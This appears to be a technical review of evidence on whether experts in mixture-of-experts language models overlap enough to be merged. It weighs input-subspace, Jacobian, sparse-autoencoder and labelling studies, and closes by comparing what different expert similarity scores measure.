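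An expert can look redundant simply because the experts ranked above it have already covered much of the token, which makes a simple comparison misleading. One test compared each lower-ranked chosen expert, in the group it was actually chosen with, to a control expert in a different group. The chosen expert explained less that was new in all 39 comparisons. A second test kept the group the same and swapped only the expert, and the chosen expert then explained more in all 39.

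They therefore varied the expert and its context separately. They ranked a token's chosen experts by router score, took one as the candidate, and treated the experts ranked above it as its context. They then tested the candidate and the highest-scoring expert that the router had not chosen, each in the real context and in alternative contexts of the same length.

For a context S, let ρ(S) be the fraction of the token's squared length that lies outside the subspaces of the experts in S. The novelty of an expert c is the share of this remainder that c explains:

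q(c | S) = [ρ(S) − ρ(S ∪ {c})] / ρ(S)

If the context leaves 0.5 unexplained and the candidate reduces that to 0.4, the candidate's novelty is 0.2. Its lead is its novelty minus the rival's. The interaction D is the lead in the real context minus the average lead in the alternative contexts. If the router picks experts that complement each other, D should be positive.

The test covered three layers in each model, with seven positions per layer in OLMoE, one in Mixtral and five in DeepSeek, for 39 cases in all. The candidate beat its rival in the real context in every case. But D was also negative in every case, with a 95% confidence interval entirely below zero.

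| Case | Lead in real context | Lead in alternative contexts | Interaction D |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE, layer 4, second expert | 0.057 | 0.154 | −0.097 |
| Mixtral, layer 16, second expert | 0.010 | 0.039 | −0.029 |
| DeepSeek, average of 15 cases | 0.026 | 0.084 | −0.058 |

A likely reason is that the router scores every expert against the same vector, so the top scorers tend to cover the same directions. When Tian and colleagues kept only comparisons in which the two contexts left almost the same amount unexplained, the interaction shrank to −0.004 in the Mixtral layer and −0.018 in DeepSeek. This matching kept less than 8% of the data, but the result suggests that the negative interaction mostly reflects how much the context has already covered.

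### What the later experts add

If the experts chosen for a token overlap heavily, the lower-ranked ones might add little. To test this, Tian and colleagues froze the routing and added each token's chosen experts one at a time, in order of router score. At each step they measured the next-token loss, which falls as the model gives the correct token a higher probability.

| Model | Additions that helped | Inconclusive additions | Largest reduction in loss |
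|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE | 17 | 4 | 0.091 |
| Mixtral | 3 | 0 | 0.005 |
| DeepSeek | 4 | 11 | 0.019 |

Adding an expert improved prediction in 24 of the 39 cases. In the other 15, the confidence interval included zero. The largest gain came from adding the second expert in OLMoE's sixteenth layer, equivalent to making the correct token about 9.5% more probable. Adding the eighth expert in that layer reduced the loss by only 0.003. In DeepSeek's seventh layer, none of the five additions had a clear effect. DeepSeek's two shared experts ran throughout, which may have reduced how much the other experts could add.

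Even a clear gain in prediction doesn't prove that the added expert computes something different. Suppose two experts are exact copies. If one is removed and the gate values stay fixed, the layer's output shrinks. Adding the copy back restores the output's size, which alone could improve prediction.

Replacing experts avoids some of this problem because it keeps the number of experts the same. In seven of nine layers, replacing the top expert did more damage than replacing all the later ones together. In the other two, OLMoE's eighth and sixteenth, replacing the seven later experts did more damage, so together they matter a great deal there.

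Tian and colleagues also trained small models of about 27 million parameters from scratch. One design had four experts per layer and used one per token, while the other had eight half-width experts and used two. The two designs needed almost the same computation, and the second had a lower loss in all three training runs, by about 0.10. But it also had more experts to choose from, so the gain may not come from using two at once.

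These experiments test the assumption about similar outputs only indirectly. Tian and colleagues measured the inputs that the router sends to experts, whereas HC-SMoE and related merging methods compare the experts' outputs. Two experts with overlapping inputs may produce outputs in quite different directions, and a method based on output similarity would correctly leave them unmerged. The frozen-route test didn't select pairs with similar outputs either. The findings are a stronger objection to M-SMoE, which groups experts by router scores and so depends on which inputs they receive.

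Two experts that receive overlapping inputs may still respond to different features, because a token's vector carries many features at once and each expert's neurons may respond to only a few of them.

### How an expert's output changes with its input

Liu measured something closer to what each expert computes. An expert's Jacobian is a table showing how much each entry of its output changes when each entry of its input changes slightly:

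Jᵢ(x) = ∂fᵢ(x) / ∂x

Liu averaged each expert's Jacobian over a text, flattened the average into a vector, and took the cosine between the vectors of two experts. A cosine of 1 means the two average responses are the same apart from their size. Liu tested three layers of Mixtral and three of Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B on two texts. The chat version of the Qwen model was HC-SMoE's main test case.

| Model | Average Jacobian cosine | Standard deviation across pairs | Average distance between input subspaces |
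|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral-8x7B | 0.034 to 0.085 | 0.016 to 0.021 | 2.06 to 2.55 |
| Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B | 0.000 to 0.001 | 0.023 to 0.024 | 2.38 to 2.69 |

The last column compares the five main directions of the inputs that the router sends to each expert. The distance between two experts is √(Σ θᵢ²), where the θᵢ are the five angles between their sets of directions, and it reaches 3.51 when all five angles are 90 degrees. The distances in the table are smaller than the roughly 3.4 expected for random subspaces in these models, so the experts' inputs partly overlap. If all five angles were equal, these distances would correspond to angles between 53 and 69 degrees.

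Liu concludes that experts perform largely unrelated operations on partly shared inputs, and warns that merging experts because their representations overlap may combine experts that compute different things. The warning applies most directly to methods that compare inputs. Liu didn't measure output similarity for the same pairs, so the study can't show whether the pairs a merging method would choose also have unrelated Jacobians.

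In a small three-layer model, Liu compared normal routing, which sends each token to two experts, with soft routing, which sends every token to all eight. Soft routing reduced the average distance between input subspaces from 2.46 to 0.48, which is unsurprising because every expert then receives every token. More informatively, it also produced some closely aligned Jacobians, which suggests that experts diverge partly because they receive different tokens.

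### What a near-zero cosine can mean

Cosines between unrelated vectors with n independent entries cluster around zero, with a standard deviation of about 1/√n. A full Mixtral Jacobian has 4,096 × 4,096 entries, so unrelated ones should have cosines of about 0.0002 in size. Mixtral's average cosines of 0.03 to 0.09 are far larger, so its experts do respond slightly alike.

This common response might come from similar neurons in different experts. *SlimMoE* (2025) compared the neurons in a random pair of Mixtral experts with those in a pair from another model, Phi-3.5-MoE. Mixtral's neurons matched much more closely, often at the same position in both experts, which may reflect how its developers initialised them.

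The Qwen results are harder to interpret. The chance value for a full Qwen Jacobian is about 0.0005, but the standard deviation across pairs is 0.023 to 0.024, nearly 50 times larger. Unrelated vectors would produce that spread if they had only 1,700 to 1,900 independent entries. A few strong directions may dominate each Jacobian, so that most of its four million entries add little independent information. Alternatively, the calculation may have reduced each Jacobian to a shorter vector. Vectors with 2,048 entries, the size of Qwen's inputs, would have a chance value of 0.022, close to the observed spread.

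Liu's appendix lists the batch size and the text length, over 16,000 tokens each, but Liu doesn't explain how the Jacobians were estimated for these large models. Liu's earlier *Mixture-of-Experts as Soft Clustering* (2026) used exact Jacobians in tiny networks and weighted each token by its gate value. With that weighting, even identical experts could score below 1, because each expert's average would give more weight to the tokens routed to it. Until the method for the large models is clear, Qwen's near-zero averages are weak evidence that its experts compute different things.

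In the tiny networks, the cosines between the experts' Jacobians ranged from −0.01 to 0.015. The chance value for Jacobians of that size is 0.016, so the experts were no more different than unrelated matrices would be. Liu trained these networks on random inputs and random targets, so there were no meaningful features for the experts to share.

Averaging can also hide agreement. Suppose two experts respond identically on one token in five and in unrelated ways on the rest. If the responses are equally strong and constant within each group of tokens, the shared part makes up 0.2 of each average and the unrelated part 0.8. The cosine is then

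0.2² / (0.2² + 0.8²) ≈ 0.06

which is about the same as Mixtral's average. A score this low is therefore compatible with full agreement on a fifth of all text.

The score also combines what an expert reads with what it writes. In the simplest case, an expert reads one direction b and writes one direction a, so its Jacobian is proportional to abᵀ. The cosine between two such experts is

cos(a₁, a₂) × cos(b₁, b₂)

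If two experts read the same feature but write in orthogonal directions, their alignment score is zero. A near-zero score therefore can't rule out that two experts respond to the same features.

The cosine also gives every input direction equal weight, even though real text uses some directions far more than others. *Geometric Regularization in MoEs* (Kim, 2026) makes this point about weight matrices. For example, suppose one expert returns a two-entry input unchanged and another reverses the sign of the second entry. Their matrices have a cosine of zero, yet the experts give identical outputs whenever the second entry is zero. If most text produces inputs like that, the experts are nearly interchangeable.

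Kim found a large gap of this kind in a model with about 130 million parameters and eight experts per layer. The average squared cosine was 0.0005 between experts' weights but 0.57 between the outputs of two experts chosen for the same token. Larger models may behave differently. *FastMMoE* (2025) found output cosines close to zero in most layers of InternVL3.5, a model that handles images and text, when it processed image tokens.

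Two experts can also have similar outputs but unrelated Jacobians. This would happen if both added nearly the same fixed vector to every token, plus small adjustments that depended on different features. Their outputs would be similar, especially as measured by HC-SMoE, which compares average outputs. Their Jacobians would be unrelated because the fixed vector doesn't change with the input, which leaves only the adjustments to determine them. An engineer could merge these experts with little immediate error and still be wrong to conclude that they capture related features.

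### Whether a few similar pairs could hide behind the average

Supporters of merging can reply that it doesn't require most experts to be alike. HC-SMoE makes 15 merges to reduce a layer from 60 experts to 45, and 60 experts form 1,770 possible pairs. Even if the average similarity across all pairs is low, a few pairs could still be similar enough to merge.

In small models, the average across pairs of experts can hide large differences between pairs. *Same-Expert Iteration Improves a Translation MoE Where Expert Communication Does Not* (2026) compared the tokens that different experts receive, on a scale where 1 means no tokens in common and 0 means identical distributions. In the first layer, the average was 0.89, but the closest pair scored 0.03. Liu's earlier study of a three-layer language model found an average Jacobian cosine of −0.04 with a standard deviation of 0.24, so some pairs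 were far more strongly related than the average. Liu accepts that low alignment doesn't rule out redundancy by other measures.

The large models can have far fewer hidden pairs of similar experts. Mixtral's eight experts form only 28 pairs per layer, and the averages and standard deviations Liu reports rule out any cosine above about 0.2 in the tested layers. In a Qwen layer, a standard deviation of 0.024 across 1,770 pairs allows at most one pair with a cosine near 1, or four with cosines of 0.5, and only if all the other cosines are almost exactly zero. If Liu's estimates are sound, these layers contain almost no near-copies, so merging there must rely on experts that give similar outputs on real text but don't have similar average Jacobians.

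The choice of layers and similarity measure may explain why the Mixtral result seems to conflict with Zhang and colleagues' finding that several experts in Mixtral's first layer had similarity scores above 0.7. Liu tested the third, sixteenth and twenty-ninth layers, and Zhang and colleagues used CKA, which can be high even when experts' outputs point in different directions.

Experts can be redundant as a group even if no two are alike. Similarly, three arrows on a flat page span only two dimensions, even if they point 120 degrees apart. *Experts Exhibit Structured Redundancy* estimated how many independent directions the experts' average outputs span in DeepSeek-V2-Lite and Qwen3-30B-A3B. The estimates were at most about 65% of the number of experts in every layer. Advocates of compression can also cite this result, because it suggests that a smaller set of experts could cover much of the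 same output space, but it doesn't show that any two experts are alike.

Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) provide more direct evidence about pairs in *SAE Interprets MoE*. They trained sparse autoencoders on the combined outputs of three layers of Qwen3-30B-A3B. Because a layer's output is a weighted sum of expert outputs, they could calculate how much each expert contributed to each candidate feature. They counted an expert as dominating a feature if it supplied at least 20% of the total contribution, averaged over a large body of text.

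The overlap between two experts was measured as the number of features that both dominate divided by the number that at least one dominates. The median overlap was about 0.0001, and roughly 40% of pairs shared no dominated features. Since Tian and colleagues found heavily overlapping inputs in the base version of the same model, this is good evidence that experts can share a region of input space and still produce different outputs there.

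The overlap was uneven, as supporters of merging would expect. The top 10% of pairs accounted for about 80% of all shared features, and the closest pair had an overlap of 0.317. But even among pairs with an overlap above 0.05, the shared features typically made up only 16% to 18% of the smaller expert's set. The closest experts are therefore mostly partial matches, each dominating many features that the other doesn't.

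These figures may understate the similarity. If the router picks one of two near-identical experts much more often than the other, the less-used expert may fall below the 20% threshold for every feature they share. Each autoencoder also has more than a million entries, so it may split one broad feature into many narrow ones. Two experts that handle different versions of that feature would then seem to share no features.

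## The case that features are not divided up by expert

Lasy and colleagues see each expert as a collection of largely unrelated features. One expert in their study responded both to C++ preprocessor directives and to herbs and spices. They therefore question whether an expert has a describable set of features that researchers can compare with another expert's. Supporters and critics of merging both assume that it does, though they disagree about how much experts overlap.

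### Why an expert might hold unrelated features

Text contains far more narrow subjects and patterns than any layer has experts, so each expert must handle several. Lasy and colleagues call these micro-domains. Anatomy and diseases, for example, are micro-domains within medical text. Under the Domain Specialisation Hypothesis, each expert handles related micro-domains that together make up a broad subject such as medicine. Lasy and colleagues favour the Superposed Specialisation Hypothesis, under which the same expert handles unrelated micro-domains.

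One reason to expect a single expert to capture unrelated features is that features interfere with each other only when they occur together. Bruises and diodes rarely come up in the same passage, so one expert can handle both with little interference.

The other reason is the training penalty for spreading tokens unevenly over the experts. If a training batch is small and mostly about one subject, the penalty pushes the router to spread that subject over many experts. This argument looks weaker for OLMoE, whose batches contain four million tokens and presumably cover many subjects.

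### How RouterInterp finds an expert's features

RouterInterp starts with a sparse autoencoder trained on the running state just before a layer's attention step. This gives 32,768 candidate features per layer for OLMoE and 131,072 for gpt-oss-20b. The method then measures how close each expert comes to selection. Let s(x) be the expert's router score and τ(x) the k-th highest score among the other experts. The margin is

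m(x) = s(x) − τ(x)

and the router picks the expert when the margin is positive. In gpt-oss-20b, where k is 4, an expert has to beat the fourth-best of its rivals.

A feature's contribution to the margin is approximately

c(x) = z(x) d · ∇m(x)

Here z is how active the feature is, d is its direction in the running state, and ∇m is the rate at which the margin changes as the running state changes. A positive contribution means that removing the feature would make the router less likely to pick the expert. Some features are active on nearly all text, so RouterInterp scores each one by a difference:

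S = E[c⁺ | expert chosen] − E[c⁺ | expert not chosen]

where c⁺ is c with negative values set to zero. Each expert keeps its highest-scoring features, and no feature can belong to more than one expert. This rule brings out what distinguishes the experts, but it also means that the method can't detect features that two experts share.

Finally, a language model writes a description of the expert after reading passages in which each feature is active, some routed to the expert and some not. For one expert in layer 12 of gpt-oss-20b, the description covers words for injuries, code and mathematical notation, the endings of brand names, and electronic components.

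### How unrelated the features are

For each expert, Lasy and colleagues took the 20 features that best predicted its selection, had a language model describe each feature, and sorted the descriptions into about 50 clusters by meaning. An expert with a single subject would have all 20 features in one cluster. On average, an expert's features fell into 11.3 clusters in layer 20 of gpt-oss-20b and 10.8 in layer 15 of OLMoE. Random assignment to 50 equal clusters would give about 16.6.

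Each expert's features are therefore much closer to a random collection than to a single subject, though they have some coherence. The rule that no two experts can have the same feature may exaggerate the variety within each expert, because it splits a subject's features among the experts that share that subject. This effect is probably small in gpt-oss-20b, where each expert has thousands of candidate features.

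A more serious problem is that the clusters group features by the meaning of their descriptions, so an expert that does one task across many subjects would look like a random collection. Several triggers of the layer 12 expert are pieces of words, such as "bruis" in "bruises" and "rect" in "rectifiers", and the brand names also involve word endings. Completing unusual words might explain much of this list, but not the code and punctuation. Lasy and colleagues leave open whether experts group tokens by similar content or by the processing they need.

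They also tested how well the features predict routing, using the F1 score. F1 combines precision P, the share of positive predictions that are right, with recall R, the share of true cases found:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

In layer 20 of gpt-oss-20b, a predictor of routing scored 0.789 using all 128 active features per token, 0.617 using eight, and 0.280 using one. Routing therefore depends on many features. But a broad subject like medicine would also consist of many features, so this result doesn't show that the features are unrelated.

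### What one score per pair would hide

If each expert is a collection of unrelated features, a single similarity score averages over functions that may have little to do with each other. Suppose a calibration set contains ten kinds of text in equal amounts. One pair of experts has identical outputs on one kind and perpendicular outputs on the other nine. Another pair has a cosine similarity of 0.1 on every kind. Both pairs average 0.1, although the first pair shares one function and the second may share none.

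The score also depends on the mix of text in the sample. If 40% of the sample were the kind of text on which the first pair agrees, that pair's average would rise to 0.4, while the other pair's would stay at 0.1.

Lasy and colleagues did not measure how much experts share, so this consequence is an inference from their findings. It fits well with Zhuo and colleagues' finding that even the closest experts match only partially. Chen and colleagues' tests count against it, because changing the calibration text had a fairly small effect.

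### The evidence for experts with one task

Herbst and colleagues argue that an expert's function can be described. They start from their finding that single neurons are more often dedicated to one concept in experts than in dense networks. For each concept, they collected 5,000 tokens, half of them with the concept, but for mixture-of-experts models they kept only the tokens that the router sent to the expert under test. They reported the best layer in each model and, in mixture-of-experts models, the best expert in that layer.

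The best experts often scored nearly as well with one neuron as with many. OLMoE uses about a billion parameters per token but beat a dense model from the same family that uses seven times as many. Sparser routing was also associated with cleaner neurons. Mixtral, which runs a quarter of its experts on each token, scored lower than Qwen3-30B-A3B, which runs a sixteenth.

The comparison favours mixture-of-experts models in two ways. OLMoE has 1,024 experts to pick the best from, whereas a dense model has only one network per layer. Filtering by routing can also leave an expert with mostly positive examples, which makes it easy to score highly. If 90% of the tokens have the concept, a probe that always predicts yes scores 0.95. Even a clean neuron for every concept would show only that the model has such neurons somewhere, not that each expert specialises, since one expert could contain clean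 neurons for many unrelated concepts.

Herbst and colleagues argue that the router prevents this by sending each expert a related set of tokens. To test whether whole experts have coherent jobs, they labelled hundreds of them in OLMoE, ERNIE-4.5 and Qwen3-30B-A3B. An expert can receive a token and output almost nothing, so they ranked passages by the size of its contribution:

g(x) ‖f(x)‖

A language model read the expert's 20 top passages and the words that the expert promoted most at those points, then wrote a one-sentence label. A language model then used the label to judge 10 passages on which the expert was active and 10 on which other experts were active. Most labels scored above 0.8, and those for Qwen3 often scored above 0.9. Always answering yes would score 0.67.

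The labels describe narrow tasks more often than broad subjects. One OLMoE expert completes chemical names from their parts, and another supplies rules from role-playing games. One Qwen3 expert responds to the administrative geography of Iran.

Herbst and colleagues also tried to show this preference for narrow tasks numerically. They sorted the model's vocabulary into between 10 and 5,000 groups and compared the words each expert promotes with the average for its layer. In late layers, experts stood out far more with 5,000 groups than with 10. But splitting groups into smaller ones never reduces this kind of difference, so almost any expert would stand out more with finer groups.

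### The attribution check

To test whether the labels predict what experts do on new text, Herbst and colleagues chose ten random experts from each of three OLMoE layers. For each expert, they used the label to generate 20 sentences, each with a trigger word that should activate the expert and a later target word that the expert should promote. In "We need to address the elephant in the room", the trigger is the second "the" and the target is "room". They then ranked all the experts in the layer by how much each one's output directly raised the target's score.

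In most cases the labelled expert ranked first or among the top eight. In 80% of cases, the router didn't choose it on sentences written for other experts.

These figures are weaker evidence than they seem. OLMoE runs only eight of the 64 experts in each layer, so any chosen expert that raises the target's score is automatically in the top eight. A random expert would also go unchosen 87.5% of the time. The useful evidence is that the router consistently chose the labelled expert on the sentences written for it, so the labels do identify something the expert does. But every matched sentence was based on the label, so the check could not reveal anything else the expert does.

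### Whether one label can fit a union of features

Lasy and colleagues reran this labelling method on a harder test, with 15 passages routed to the expert and 85 not. They drew the 15 from everything the router sent to the expert, including tokens on which the expert's output was weak.

| How the description was produced | gpt-oss-20b | OLMoE |
|---|---|---|
| RouterInterp, examples grouped by feature | 0.492 | 0.602 |
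| Herbst and colleagues' method, strongest outputs | 0.383 | 0.305 |
| List of the expert's 100 most frequent tokens | 0.299 | 0.342 |
| Always answering yes | 0.261 | 0.261 |

For 19% of the OLMoE experts, the labels from Herbst and colleagues' method were so narrow that they scored zero. Stricter marking and a smaller share of positive passages explain part of the drop from the method's original scores, but how the test samples positive passages also matters. Suppose a label fits a tenth of the passages routed to an expert and no others. Its F1 is 1 if the test draws positive examples only from that tenth, but 0.18 if it draws them from all the passages routed to the expert, because recall falls to 0.1.

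Both sets of results can therefore be right, because a single label can accurately describe what an expert does most strongly and still miss most of what it handles. Herbst and colleagues' ranking has an advantage, since some of the tokens in the harder test may hardly affect the expert's output. RouterInterp counts a feature if it helps the router choose the expert, whether or not the expert uses it.

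A longer description doesn't solve the problem either. RouterInterp used 45 features per expert, and its best version for gpt-oss-20b had a precision of 0.47 and a recall of 0.64. Going from 25 features to 45 lengthened the descriptions by about 90 tokens and raised the score by only 0.03. At least for gpt-oss-20b, neither a single task nor a list of features comes close to fully describing when an expert is active.

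### Clean neurons inside mixed experts

Toy models show how experts can represent features more cleanly than dense networks do and still mix some of them together. In *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts*, Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson (2025) trained small networks to compress and reconstruct a list of artificial features. Because the researchers had created the features, they could see exactly where the networks represented each one.

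A dense network with six internal dimensions represented 10 of 20 features, and any of these could interfere with any other. A network of three experts, with two dimensions per expert, represented 8, and only features in the same expert interfered with each other. Among larger networks of equal total size, those with more experts had even less superposition, although the dense network reconstructed its inputs slightly better.

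In another test, Chaudhari and colleagues trained 100 networks, each with 100 features and ten experts, and sent each input to only one expert. Of the 1,000 experts, 461 represented no feature cleanly, 387 represented one, 138 represented two and 14 represented more. The networks averaged about seven clean features each, so they mixed most of the 100 features with others or left them out.

The router's starting weights largely determined which features an expert represented cleanly. When the researchers initially assigned five random features to each expert, each expert cleanly represented only the most important of them. An expert's collection of features may therefore be partly an accident of how training began. These networks have a single layer and independent features, so they are better evidence that this can happen than of how often it happens in language models.

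Lasy and colleagues see no conflict with their hypothesis. If features compete for space only within an expert, it makes sense for each expert to hold features that rarely occur together. Each feature can then have fairly clean neurons, even though the expert as a whole holds a mixture.

Shrinking the experts reduces the mixing but doesn't end it. Ternovtsii and Bilak (2026), in *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts*, trained a small language model with 8,192 experts, each of which reads one direction and writes one direction. They inspected the ten words that each expert promotes most. Only about 15% of the experts had words from one clear category, and about 65% were moderately mixed, although they describe such experts as monosemantic by construction.

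Their model also provides good support for comparing outputs. Automatically grouping the experts by the words they promote turned up 36 that promote small whole numbers. An expert with only one output direction can't write a second feature in another direction, so similar outputs do imply a related written feature, at least where the direction has a clear meaning. This isn't guaranteed for ordinary experts, which have hundreds or thousands of output directions.

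### Whether experts have matching neurons

In *A Closer Look into Mixture-of-Experts in Large Language Models*, Lo, Huang and colleagues looked for matching neurons in different experts. They treat each neuron as a tiny expert, since W_gate controls whether it fires much as the router controls whether an expert runs. They compared the weights of experts in Mixtral, DeepSeek-MoE and xAI's large model Grok-1, then reordered the neurons to find the best match.

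The weights of Mixtral's experts mostly had cosine similarities of 0.2 to 0.4, and their neurons were already close to the best order for matching one expert to another. In DeepSeek-MoE and Grok-1, the similarities were near zero, and reordering the neurons raised them only to the order of 0.01. Picking the best matches among thousands of unrelated neurons would produce about the same increase, so it is not evidence that neurons in one expert have real counterparts in another.

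The difference probably comes from Mixtral's origins. Its experts have a cosine similarity of about 0.6 with the feed-forward networks of Mistral 7B, a dense model from the same company. If each expert were the Mistral network plus its own independent changes, the expected cosine between two experts would be 0.6², or 0.36, within the range Lo and colleagues found. Mixtral's developers haven't disclosed how they trained it. Inherited neurons would still give the experts related features, but we could infer little from this about models trained from scratch.

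The same caution applies to the evidence that experts with similar outputs have similar neurons. In Mixtral, output similarity and neuron similarity both mostly declined with depth and rose again in the last layer. But in Grok-1, the experts' outputs were highly similar on every token of a six-word prompt, although their weights were almost unrelated. Lo and colleagues suggest that each Grok expert, with 32,768 neurons, is large enough to learn comprehensive knowledge separately. The prompt is very short, but the result is a direct example of similar outputs without matching neurons.

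They also found that experts with similar router rows tended to have similar W_gate weights. The squared correlation averaged 0.33 in Mixtral and 0.40 in DeepSeek-MoE, but it was at most 0.07 for W_up and W_down. Two experts that the router scores alike may therefore respond to somewhat similar inputs without producing similar outputs.

### When a fact depends on several experts

Some knowledge may not belong to any one expert. In *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models*, Lu, Modarressi and colleagues (2026) gave models the start of a factual statement and measured how strongly they preferred the true ending to a false one. They then added noise to the subject's name, which weakened the preference, and restored parts of the model's original computation to see which parts brought the preference back.

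In Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base, restoring the whole output of layer 44 raised the preference by 0.901. Restoring the contribution of one recurrent expert, number 69, raised it by 0.463, about half as much, and 0.400 more than the average for other active experts. Inserting the expert's contribution from a different fact lowered the preference by 0.032. The expert so writes different information for different facts, and a label such as "recalls facts" omits this difference.

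In Mixtral, by contrast, restoring all of layer 19 raised the preference by 0.457, but restoring only the selected expert raised it by 0.099, less than restoring its active partner typically did. Restoring the two experts that the router had originally chosen raised the preference by 0.303 more on average than restoring random pairs. That comparison favors the original pair, because restoring an expert that the router used in neither run has no effect. In the 70 cases where the two runs together used more than two experts, restoring the original pair raised the preference by 0.176 more than restoring other pairs of those experts.

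This is moderate evidence that some facts in Mixtral depend on a set of experts. Comparing experts one pair at a time could miss such knowledge if two experts are both needed because they contribute different parts.

### Neurons, features or experts

Neurons are a promising unit for comparing experts because each one has a trigger and a fixed direction it writes. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron adds two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled, though it can still add different concepts at different times. They also found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers, which makes it easier to interpret what two neurons write.

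However, a useful comparison of two experts would have to match groups of neurons, because a single matching neuron would not show that both experts store the same fact. Shone and Dunlap usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, although most of these neurons represented related concepts.

Such groups may be fairly small. When Tigges and colleagues switched off the weakest 92.2% of expert neuron activations in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, the model's loss rose by only 2.9%. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the same limit on loss to 23 models, six of them mixture-of-experts. In the dense families, larger models needed more neurons per token, but a smaller share of their total. The largest Gemma 3 model needed about twenty times as many as the smallest. Needing more neurons makes comparisons harder in larger models, but doesn't mean that their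 individual neurons have mixed roles.

Lasy and colleagues found that sparse autoencoder features predicted routing better than "neurons" did (0.730 versus 0.586 in layer 12 of gpt-oss-20b). But these "neurons" were entries of the running state, not neurons inside experts, so the result doesn't contradict the evidence that expert neurons are clean.

Features that predict routing are only part of what experts read. *Polysemantic Experts, Monosemantic Paths* splits the running state into a part that drives the router and a part that has no effect on it. Across six model designs, the second part carried surface features such as language, word identity and position. Experts receive both parts, so two experts could read the same surface feature without RouterInterp detecting it.

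Comparing neurons one by one could also find partial matches that a whole-expert score would miss. Each routed expert in DeepSeek-MoE has 1,408 neurons. If 20 of them had exact counterparts in another expert and the rest were unrelated, the two experts would share 20 features, but their average similarity would be only about 0.014.

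## What a similarity score between experts measures

We need to know what a similarity score measures before concluding from a high score that two experts compute the same function. Researchers use several scores, and the same pair of experts can look identical by one and opposite by another. In the table, E is the average over the tokens in the calibration set, and μᵢ = E[fᵢ(x)] is expert i's average output.

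| Score | Formula | Changes that don't affect it |
|---|---|---|
| Mean-output distance | ‖μᵢ − μⱼ‖ | Any change in how outputs vary around their average |
| Mean squared gap | E‖fᵢ(x) − fⱼ(x)‖² | Adding the same vector to both outputs |
| Per-token cosine | E[cos(fᵢ(x), fⱼ(x))] | Lengthening or shortening an output on any token |
| CKA | ‖X̃ᵢᵀX̃ⱼ‖² / (‖X̃ᵢᵀX̃ᵢ‖ ‖X̃ⱼᵀX̃ⱼ‖) | Rotating, reflecting or rescaling all of one expert's outputs, or adding a constant to them |
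| Jacobian alignment | cos(E[Jᵢ(x)], E[Jⱼ(x)]) | Rescaling one expert's outputs, or adding a constant to them |

HC-SMoE uses the mean-output distance, Sub-MoE uses the per-token cosine, and Zhang and colleagues use CKA. Liu's Jacobian alignment compares how two experts respond to small changes in their input. In the CKA formula, X̃ᵢ is the matrix of expert i's outputs, with one row per token and each column's average subtracted, and the bars mean the square root of the sum of squared entries. Liu and colleagues use this version of CKA in ITC-MoE. It gives the same number as the earlier formula when the similarity between outputs is measured by dot products.

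### What the average output leaves out

Write d(x) = fᵢ(x) − fⱼ(x) for the gap between two experts' outputs on one token. The average gap is μᵢ − μⱼ, so we can split each gap into this average and a remainder e(x) that averages to zero. The squared length is then

‖d(x)‖² = ‖μᵢ − μⱼ‖² + 2(μᵢ − μⱼ) · e(x) + ‖e(x)‖²

Averaging over tokens removes the middle term, because e(x) averages to zero. The average of the last term is the total variance of the gap, which is the sum of the diagonal entries of its covariance matrix. Therefore

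E‖fᵢ − fⱼ‖² = ‖μᵢ − μⱼ‖² + tr Cov(fᵢ − fⱼ)

HC-SMoE measures only the first term on the right. Neither term can be negative, so a large distance between average outputs proves that two experts differ. HC-SMoE relies on small distances, which don't prove that two experts agree, because the variance term can still be large. The error bound that Chen and colleagues give for merging depends on the gaps on individual tokens, so it supports merging a pair with similar averages only if the variance term is small too.

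Averaging each expert's outputs lets Chen and colleagues store only one vector per expert. A full table of similarities between the 65,536 tokens in their calibration set would have more than four billion entries for each expert. They also argue that the average output captures contextual information from the input. The average does depend on the kind of text in the sample, but it loses the differences between individual tokens' outputs.

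### A pair that looks both identical and different

Suppose the input x is +1 on half of the tokens and −1 on the other half, and two experts compute

f₁(x) = (1, x) and f₂(x) = (1, −x)

When x is +1, one expert outputs (1, 1) and the other outputs (1, −1). When x is −1, the outputs swap. Both experts therefore average (1, 0), so their mean-output distance is 0. HC-SMoE would merge them before any pair with different averages.

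But on every token, the gap between their outputs is (0, 2x), which has squared length 4. The mean squared gap is therefore also 4, and all of it comes from the variance term that HC-SMoE leaves out. The dot product of the two outputs is 1 × 1 + x × (−x) = 1 − 1 = 0, so the per-token cosine is 0.

CKA compares the dot products between each expert's outputs on pairs of inputs. For inputs x and x′, the dot product is 1 + xx′ for the first expert and 1 + (−x)(−x′) for the second. These are equal, so CKA is 1. With only two possible inputs, any two experts whose outputs vary would score 1. But these two would score 1 with any number of inputs, because the second expert's outputs are a mirror image of the first's and reflection doesn't change CKA.

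Both experts detect the same feature, the sign of x, but respond to it in opposite ways. Averaging their outputs gives (1, 0) on every token, which erases the feature. The CKA score of 1 correctly indicates that the experts respond to the same feature, but it does not mean that one could replace the other.

Small changes to the example show where the other scores fail. The Jacobian scores assume that the same formulas hold for x between −1 and +1.

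| Pair of experts | Mean-output distance | Mean squared gap | Per-token cosine | CKA | Jacobian alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, x) and (1, −x) | 0 | 4 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| (10, x) and (10, −x) | 0 | 4 | 0.98 | 1 | −1 |
| (1, x) and (10, 10x) | 9 | 162 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (1, x) and (−10, x) | 11 | 121 | −0.63 | 1 | 1 |
| (1, x, 0) and (1, 0, x) | 0 | 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |

Raising the constant from 1 to 10 lifts the cosine from 0 to 0.98, although the difference between the experts' outputs stays the same. When one expert's outputs are ten times the other's, the cosine is 1 but the difference is large. Jacobian alignment is also 1 for experts that output (1, x) and (−10, x), because a constant doesn't change with the input, even though the constant makes up most of the second expert's output.

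### Long and short outputs

The mean squared gap comes closest to measuring what merging requires, but it depends heavily on the length of the outputs. Two experts with opposite outputs of length 0.1 have a squared gap of 0.04, while two with outputs of length 10 and a cosine of 0.99 have a squared gap of 2. A method that groups experts by distance would therefore pair the experts with opposite outputs first. This is reasonable for compression, since short outputs barely affect the layer, but we shouldn't infer from it that those experts share features.

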